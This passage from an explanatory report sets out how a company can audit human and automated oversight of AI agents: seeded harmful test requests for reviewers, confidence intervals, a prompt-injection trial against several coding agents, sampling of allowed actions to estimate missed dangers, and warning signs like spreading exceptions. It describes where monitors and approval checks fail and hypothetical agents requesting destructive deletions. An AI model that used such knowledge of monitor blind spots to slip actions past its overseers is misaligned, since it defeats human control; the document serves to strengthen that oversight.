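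The imaginary company could test its four reviewers, who handle 600 approval requests a day, like this:

1. **Write realistic, harmless cases.** One might be a request to delete an invented volume of "live bookings" during a task about the test environment. The enforcement point discards the request whatever the reviewer answers. Two people who know the work should agree beforehand that the screen gives a careful reviewer enough information to refuse.
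2. **Add harmless twins.** Each bad case needs a similar one that deserves approval, since a reviewer who refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score.
3. **Keep the cases rare.** If one request in ten is a test, reviewers will read more carefully than they normally do.
4. **Tell staff that tests happen, but not when.** Staff should also know who sees the results.
5. **Reveal each test soon after the decision.** Otherwise, a reviewer who refuses one may spend an hour investigating an agent that did nothing wrong.
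6. **Don't punish single misses.** A reviewer who catches 75% of bad requests will still miss two in a row one time in 16.

The third step involves a compromise between realism and speed. With one bad seeded case per 100 requests, the company collects 60 results in ten working days. One per 1,000 would be more realistic, but collecting 60 results would take 100 working days. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) planted wrong figures in financial drafts and found that an AI reviewer checked more lines when told that errors were more common. That experiment didn't involve people, but the approval studies described earlier suggest a similar effect in people. One in 100 is a sensible start, as long as the company treats the result as optimistic.

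Announcing the tests also makes the result look better than normal performance, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. Secret tests would avoid this, but staff who discovered them would have good reason to distrust their employer. Announced tests still give reviewers practice at checking, which is part of why Ghanem recommends seeded faults. If a company stops testing after one good result, its reviewers may become less vigilant than they were when tested.

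Punishing reviewers for missing test cases would make the test results unreliable, because reviewers would start to refuse anything unfamiliar or warn each other when a test appeared. The pattern across reviewers is more useful than any one person's score. If three of the four miss the same case, the screen probably doesn't show something they need to see.

The company can also seed test cases earlier in the process, as actions that an agent appears to propose, so that they go through the automatic check before any reach a reviewer. Suppose the check blocks 80 of 100 such cases, sends six to a reviewer, and allows the other 14. If the reviewer refuses three of the six, the reviewer's catch rate is 50%, while the check and the reviewer together catch 83% of all the cases. Of the 17 missed cases, 14 never reached a reviewer.

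To find out whether two checks tend to fail on the same cases, Ghanem proposes a ratio, which is the share of cases both miss divided by the share they would both miss if their errors were unrelated. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, the testers and the classifier both missed 110 commands, or 10.4%. Unrelated errors would have produced 9.5%, so the ratio is about 1.1. The ratio could not have been much higher, because the testers missed most commands. A ratio well above 1 would be a reason to replace one of the checks with a different kind, such as a deterministic rule.

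Test cases lose their value once people or agents learn them, so Ghanem advises keeping them secret and changing them regularly.

### How much 60 tests can show

Suppose the four reviewers catch 45 of the 60 bad cases, which is 75%. Another 60 cases would probably have given a somewhat different figure. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, if the company repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true catch rate. One standard method, the Wilson interval, works like this:

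```
p = cases caught ÷ n        (here 45 ÷ 60 = 0.75)
z = 1.96                    (for a 95% interval)

middle     = (p + z²/(2n)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)
half-width = z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ÷ (1 + z²/n)
```

For 45 out of 60, the middle is 0.735 and the half-width is 0.107, so the interval runs from about 63% to 84%. The company can be fairly confident that its reviewers catch more than half of bad requests like these, but not that they catch three-quarters. If they caught only 39 of 60 the next time, the fall from 75% to 65% could easily be due to chance. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many cases.

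A single reviewer's score is much less certain. If a reviewer catches 11 of 15 cases, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from roughly 48% to 89%, which is too wide to tell a poor reviewer from an excellent one.

Published figures have the same problem. Auto mode's 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so its interval, given earlier, is roughly 9% to 30%. That interval accounts only for chance, not for any bias in how Anthropic found the cases.

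### What zero successes in 720 attempts means

A sample can be smaller than it looks, as in the July 2026 trial of prompt injection that Anthropic commissioned from the testing company Trajectory Labs. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen and ran each one ten times per model, so the 720 attempts on each model covered only 72 different scenarios. An attack counted as successful if, outside a test, it would have led to irreversible harm such as a leak of sensitive data or financial fraud.

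The trial tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with the same browser connection, which Trajectory Labs had built, so it didn't cover any protections in the two companies' own browser tools. Trajectory Labs had refined the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model not included in the reported results.

| Model and setting | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, with auto mode | 0% for each |
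| Anthropic's latest models, with no permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with Codex's automatic review | 5.83% (42 of 720) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with full access and no review | 19.03% (137 of 720) |

The true success rate may be above zero even if no attempt succeeds in a test. If each attempt had an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of seeing no successes in n attempts would be (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, so 3 ÷ n serves as an upper bound on p with 95% confidence. For 720 independent attempts, the bound is about 0.4%.

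But ten runs of one scenario are not independent, because a model that resists an attack once will probably resist it again. If all ten runs always had the same result, the trial would contain only 72 independent tests, and the bound would be 3 ÷ 72, or about 4%. The right figure is between 0.4% and 4%, depending on how alike the repeats are.

Either bound applies only to attacks similar to the 72. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, responded to the results by asking for more independent confirmation. Less than three weeks later, an outside researcher reported an attack on auto mode that usually worked, according to Willison (2026).

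The zero in the trial is also weaker evidence for auto mode than it seems, because Anthropic's models already resisted more than 99.9% of the attacks without any permission checks, which left auto mode almost nothing to stop. Codex's automatic review had more attacks to stop, and it cut successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by about 69%. OpenAI has since released a new version of that review, which could change the result.

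### Finding the misses that nobody reported

A seeded test covers only dangers that its author thought of. To find the others, someone has to read actions that the check allowed, since the flagged cases don't include any that it missed. Suppose two checks each flag 100 actions and are right about 80. A reviewer who reads only flagged cases would rate them equally, even if one missed five dangerous actions and the other missed 500.

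*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) reports a simulation of errors in American food-assistance payments. Even when the AI found every error of the kinds it could detect, reviewing only the cases it flagged brought 21 jurisdictions to their target. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised that to 27, because people could find kinds of errors that the AI couldn't. But flagged cases got no second review under the combined method, so any error the first reviewer failed to correct remained. A company's random sample should therefore include requests that a person approved as well as actions that software allowed.

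This example uses invented results to show how to turn a sample into an estimate. A company's agents make 1.2 million tool calls in 20 working days, and the check allows nearly all of them. One reviewer reads 150 randomly chosen allowed calls a day, which takes five hours at two minutes each. After 20 days, the reviewer has read 3,000 calls and found three that the check should have blocked. Over the same period, the check correctly blocked 2,000 other calls.

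```
estimated misses = allowed calls × dangerous share of the sample
                 = 1,200,000 × 3/3,000 = 1,200

false negative rate = misses ÷ (misses + dangerous calls blocked)
                    = 1,200 ÷ (1,200 + 2,000) = about 38%
```

The estimate is rough because it rests on only three cases, but it is still far more informative than an empty incident log. The 95% interval runs from about 400 to 3,500 misses, which puts the false negative rate between 17% and 64%.

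The estimate also assumes that the reviewer recognises every dangerous call in the sample. If seeded tests show that the reviewer catches 75% of dangerous calls, dividing 1,200 by 0.75 gives 1,600 misses and a false negative rate of about 44%.

Random review works poorly for very rare dangers. If the reviewer had found no misses in the 3,000 calls, there could still have been as many as 1,200, using the upper bound of 3 ÷ n. The company can sample risky actions more heavily, for example by reading 300 of the month's 2,000 deletions. It should calculate the miss rate for deletions separately, because mixing them with ordinary calls would make the overall rate look too high.

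Mistakes found later are another source of evidence about reviewers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes taking a random sample of AI-generated work and tracking what kind of human review each piece had, how much AI helped with that review, and when any defect was found. A defect found in a live system after a reviewer approved the work counts as that reviewer's miss, even if it caused no incident.

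### Telling a review from a click

The action log described earlier shows what the agent did. An auditor also needs a record of what the reviewer did, which UK regulators already ask for in decisions about people. For two requests to delete live data, it might look like this:

| What to record | Probably a click | Probably a review |
|---|---|---|
| Time opened and time decided | 14:02:10 and 14:02:11 | 10:15:20 and 10:17:45 |
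| What the reviewer looked at | Only the request | The inventory entry and the agent's last ten steps |
| View recorded before any AI recommendation | None | "This task shouldn't touch live data" |
| Decision and reason | Approved: "ok" | Refused: "The volume holds current bookings" |
| Requests already decided that day | 59 | 11 |
| Effect of the decision | The volume was deleted | The agent corrected the login setting instead |

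The record should include a copy of the screen as the reviewer saw it, because the inventory may have changed by the time of the audit. It should also show whether the reviewer had the rights to refuse. No single entry proves much, because reviewers can open a page without reading it and soon start pasting the same sentence into a required "reason" box. The entries are more convincing when they agree with the same reviewers' results on seeded tests.

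Reviewers should give their reasons when they make a decision. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) warn in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that in hindsight a company could justify any form of oversight as the best possible one.

Ghanem proposes that the reviewers and the person accountable for the risk both work outside the team that builds or runs the AI. The same separation makes sense for whoever examines the records, because the agents' developers want few interruptions and a manager with a target for clearing requests wants fast decisions. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, recommends that the provider of an AI system and the body using it record who justifies an assessment, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action. In a small company, two teams could examine each other's records.

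A company could divide this work using Gaube and colleagues' layers of oversight. A security lead could study the measures every month and change rules or screens. A compliance officer or outside auditor could check, less often, whether the lead acted on the measures. Both should be able to read the raw records, because a summary written by the audited team may leave out the worst cases.

### Checklists or experiments

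Langer and colleagues describe two ways to test whether oversight complies with the EU's AI Act. With a checklist, an auditor might confirm that the overseer has been trained and warned about automation bias, and that a stop button exists. In an empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers measure whether they notice bad outputs, intervene when they should and override those outputs correctly.

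Checklists are cheap, but an engineer answering the sixtieth permission prompt of the day could pass every item and still review poorly. Experiments can measure whether oversight works, but Langer and colleagues doubt that many companies can afford them. Experiments require expertise in studying people, their results may not apply in another setting, and nobody has settled how often to repeat them after a software update or a change of staff. Some requirements also lack an agreed right answer. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once.

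Other researchers are more confident. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) pairs each of the Act's requirements with ways to verify it, such as confirming that a person can take control at any time, which a drill can establish. Another of its methods, assessing whether operators can supervise the system and intervene when necessary, mostly restates the question it is meant to answer. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls oversight that exists only on paper "fictional" and proposes explicit tests of whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection to disagree. Ghanem goes further, attaching an indicator to each such condition and arguing that a company's own audits would produce most of the data. The paper reports no experiment, so nobody has yet shown that the indicators predict fewer accidents.

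Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment if the results are unclear. But a tired reviewer with a good training record would clearly pass the checklist, so no experiment would follow. Their concern about the resources an experiment needs is stronger for hiring or lending, where experts may disagree about the right decision, than for an agent's tool calls. Whether a volume holds live bookings, for example, has a definite answer. At two minutes each, 60 seeded cases take two hours of reviewers' time, plus the work of writing them. A company could use a checklist to confirm the basics and run seeded tests whatever the checklist shows.

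Customers of AI vendors can ask for such results now. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) argues that if anything determines whether a promised human fallback is real before the Act's postponed duties begin in December 2027, it will be contracts. A buyer could require the vendor to report its reviewers' catch rate and the number of cases used to calculate it.

### Signs of failure and what to change

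Most warning signs have an innocent explanation as well as a worrying one, so each needs a quick check before the company changes anything.

| Sign | What to check first | Change if the problem is real |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals in under two seconds | Whether the requests are near-identical repeats | Turn safe repeats into a rule, and send reviewers fewer requests with the consequences shown |
| No refusals for a month | Whether reviewers catch seeded cases | If they do, stop asking about requests that never need refusal. If they don't, redesign the screen and the workload |
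| A growing list of exceptions | Who added them, and which rule they avoid | Rewrite that rule, and give every exception an owner and an expiry date |
| A check that never blocks anything | Whether it stops a harmless forbidden action | Take it out of log-only mode, or connect it to an enforcement point |
| Actions in a database's log but not in the gateway's | Which login and route the agent used | Close the route and replace the login |
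| A catch rate that falls during the day | Whether later requests are harder | Shorten review shifts and rotate staff |
| Fast alerts but slow stops | Whether the person on call could act alone | Give that person the right to pause agents and revoke logins |
| Outsiders who notice problems first | Whether the event was in the logs | Record it if it wasn't, and add an alert for events of that kind |

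Exceptions deserve particular attention because each one can look reasonable when someone adds it. According to Anthropic, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had a standing exception for some shell commands in June 2026, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. If exceptions spread at that pace in a company, people there could be reviewing few actions within a year, even if the written policy hadn't changed.
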